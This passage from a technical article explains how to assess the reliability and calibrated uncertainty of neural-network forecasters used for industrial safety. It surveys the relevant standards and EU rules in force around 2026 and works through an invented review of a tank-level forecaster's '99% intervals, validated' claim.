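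Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini are known for the simple point that, if all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another t hours.

Testing can still support modest claims. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Ashmore adds that where it is possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. The table supports quantification for SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions that act on demand, where 30 or 300 realistic trials are feasible.

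### The estimate as one layer of protection

The usual way to reach a low accident rate is to combine several protections. Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without protection. A forecaster that gives a useful warning nine times out of ten reduces this to once in ten years. A float switch that fails to stop the pump on one demand in 100 then reduces it to once in 1,000 years.

Multiplying the two protections' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. If both use the same level sensor, a stuck sensor defeats both. Two neural networks are also a poor pair because they may fail together. Butler and Finelli argue that even separately written programs may do so, and that no feasible experiment could rule this out at very low failure rates. Members of an ensemble also share their training data, so an assessor shouldn't multiply their failure rates.

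Unlike a second network, a float switch may have logic simple enough to contain no design fault, in which case it works even on inputs that confuse the first network. Suppose the network fails in 1 of 10 dangerous cases and the chance of any fault in the switch's logic is 1 in 1,000. If those two events are independent, the chance that design faults cause both to fail is at most 1 in 10,000. Wear and electrical failures add to that chance.

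It is reasonable to credit the network's warning with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. Above that, as described earlier, the UK regulator treats an alarm and the operator's response as a safety instrumented system. About 30 realistic demands without a failure can also support a claim of a factor of ten.

The assessor should also check whether the network creates new demands on the switch. If the network controls the pump and makes one dangerous error a week, the switch has to act 52 times a year. If the switch fails independently on one demand in 100, the tank overflows about once every two years. A good uncertainty estimate can reduce the number of these errors by triggering an early handover to a plain controller, but the switch has to work when the estimate is wrong.

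### What rules and standards require in December 2026

DIN SPEC 92005 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), from the German standards institute DIN, deals specifically with uncertainty estimates in machine learning. A consortium wrote the specification. Its requirements and recommendations cover calibration, overconfidence and statistical confidence. It also includes an annex of calibration metrics and two worked examples, a drone landing and traffic sign recognition.

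Fraunhofer IESE's article *DIN SPEC 92005* stresses the need for reliable uncertainty estimates in safety-critical applications. The research institute supplied the deputy chairman of the specification's consortium. The specification's scope excludes the uncertainty criteria needed for safety functions, such as detecting people in a hazardous area. A supplier can cite the specification as evidence of sound method, but it does not define how much uncertainty is safe.

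The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, requires the developer to name at least one metric for the quality of the uncertainty estimates, with target intervals. An assessor can check this directly. The catalogue also warns that a person detector might be overconfident about people in bright clothes and still meet its overall target.

The main published document on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The float switch is an example of the second. As a technical report, the document gives guidance but sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

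Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Comments on a committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC also plans to cover how security threats affect safety. The scope does not mention calibrated uncertainty. A supplier who claims conformity with TS 22440 should state which part and which draft or edition.

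The EU AI Act is binding law, but it does not require calibrated uncertainty either. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions for use to declare the accuracy levels and metrics. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, disregard its output and stop it. A provider could declare 99% accuracy without any calibration figure, but an overseer would then have trouble deciding when to disregard the output.

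These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the start date is now 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery regulation by that same day. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, so a publicly run waterworks may have to bring an old system into compliance by then.

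Many plant models may fall outside the high-risk category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft EU guidelines, lists several conditions for AI used in water, gas, heating or electricity supply to count as high-risk. One is that the provider intends the system as a "safety component", which the July regulation defines as a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them.

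A forecaster sold only to save energy has no safety purpose, but it could still count as a safety component if its failure could flood a chemical store. Recital 55 of the original Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from this category, so an ordinary intrusion detector is probably not high-risk on this ground.

The voluntary guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies advises operators to learn in which states a model gives unreliable results, to compare its false positives with the base rate of true positives, and to set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system. A calibrated estimate would make all of this easier, but the guidance doesn't require one. It also warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

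Monitoring has its own specification, DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025). It covers only performance losses that are not caused by attacks.

| Document | Status | Requirement or advice |
|---|---|---|
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Voluntary, published 2024 | Calibration, but no criteria for safety functions |
| *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* | Voluntary, published 2023 | A metric and targets for the quality of uncertainty estimates |
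| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative, published 2024 | Methods for functional safety, nothing mandatory |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 in committee draft in April 2026 | Functional safety; no mention of calibration in its scope |
| EU AI Act | Binding, high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and human oversight |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Voluntary, published December 2025 | Error rates, monitoring and fallback thresholds |
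| DIN SPEC 91527 | Voluntary, published December 2025 | Monitoring for loss of performance |

For now, then, an assessor who wants calibrated estimates usually has to demand them in the contract or the site's own safety requirements.

### Reviewing the claim "99% intervals, validated"

In this invented case, a supplier offers a neural network that forecasts every minute what a tank's level will be ten minutes later. Operators currently stop filling when the level is 30 cm below the overflow. The supplier proposes to stop at 10 cm instead, because the product has "99% intervals, validated". The validation report spans 100 days and gives 99.1% coverage on 28,800 forecasts.

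The assessor asks the following questions. The first two need no new data, and either could end the review.

1. What decision depends on the interval? The controller stops the pump when the interval's upper limit reaches the new mark. The dangerous misses are therefore those above the interval during filling, and the report doesn't count them separately. Even if the 99% figure is right, it allows about 14 misses a day.

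2. What should the interval contain? The supplier answers that it should contain the future reading of the tank's own sensor. That is a prediction interval, the right kind, but it does not account for sensor drift. A sensor that reads 6 cm low would use up more than half of the new 10 cm margin.

3. Which data did the supplier use to set the width, and which to test it? The supplier had drawn the test forecasts at random from the same 100 days as the training and calibration data, so many were near-copies. The assessor requests a new test, with training and calibration on the first 60 days and testing on the last 40. Coverage falls to 98.4%.

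4. When do the misses occur? Filling takes one hour a day. Coverage is 99.0% at other times but only 85% during filling. In three fills, the level rose above the interval.

5. How many independent cases are there? The new test has 57,600 forecasts but only 40 fills. Three bad fills out of 40 is 7.5%, and the 95% upper bound is 18%. Even 40 clean fills would have shown only that the rate was below about 7%. Supporting a rate below 1% would take about 300 clean fills, or ten months of operation.

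6. Which operating conditions are missing? All 100 days were between May and August, and the second inlet pump never ran. The supplier has to test winter operation and the second pump, or exclude them from the claim.

7. Could someone choose the inputs? The supplier tested no manipulated readings. The stated coverage therefore says nothing about an attacker who falsifies the level within the interval.

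8. What happens after installation? The supplier plans to retrain the network every month but has no test that a new version must pass. Nobody at the site is responsible for logging coverage or switching to the fallback.

9. What stops the pump if the interval is wrong? The site's high-level alarm uses the same sensor as the forecaster, so one faulty sensor could disable both.

The ninth answer alone is enough to reject the new filling limit. A better network wouldn't change that, because the site needs a separate float switch in any case. With the 30 cm limit unchanged, operators could still use the forecast as advice, and the assessor could accept a narrower claim:

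"The intervals were tested on data from 1 July to 9 August 2026, which were collected after the training and calibration data. They contained 85% of readings during filling and 99.0% at other times. The level rose above the interval in 3 of 40 fills. These results do not cover winter operation, the second inlet pump, sensor drift or manipulated readings."
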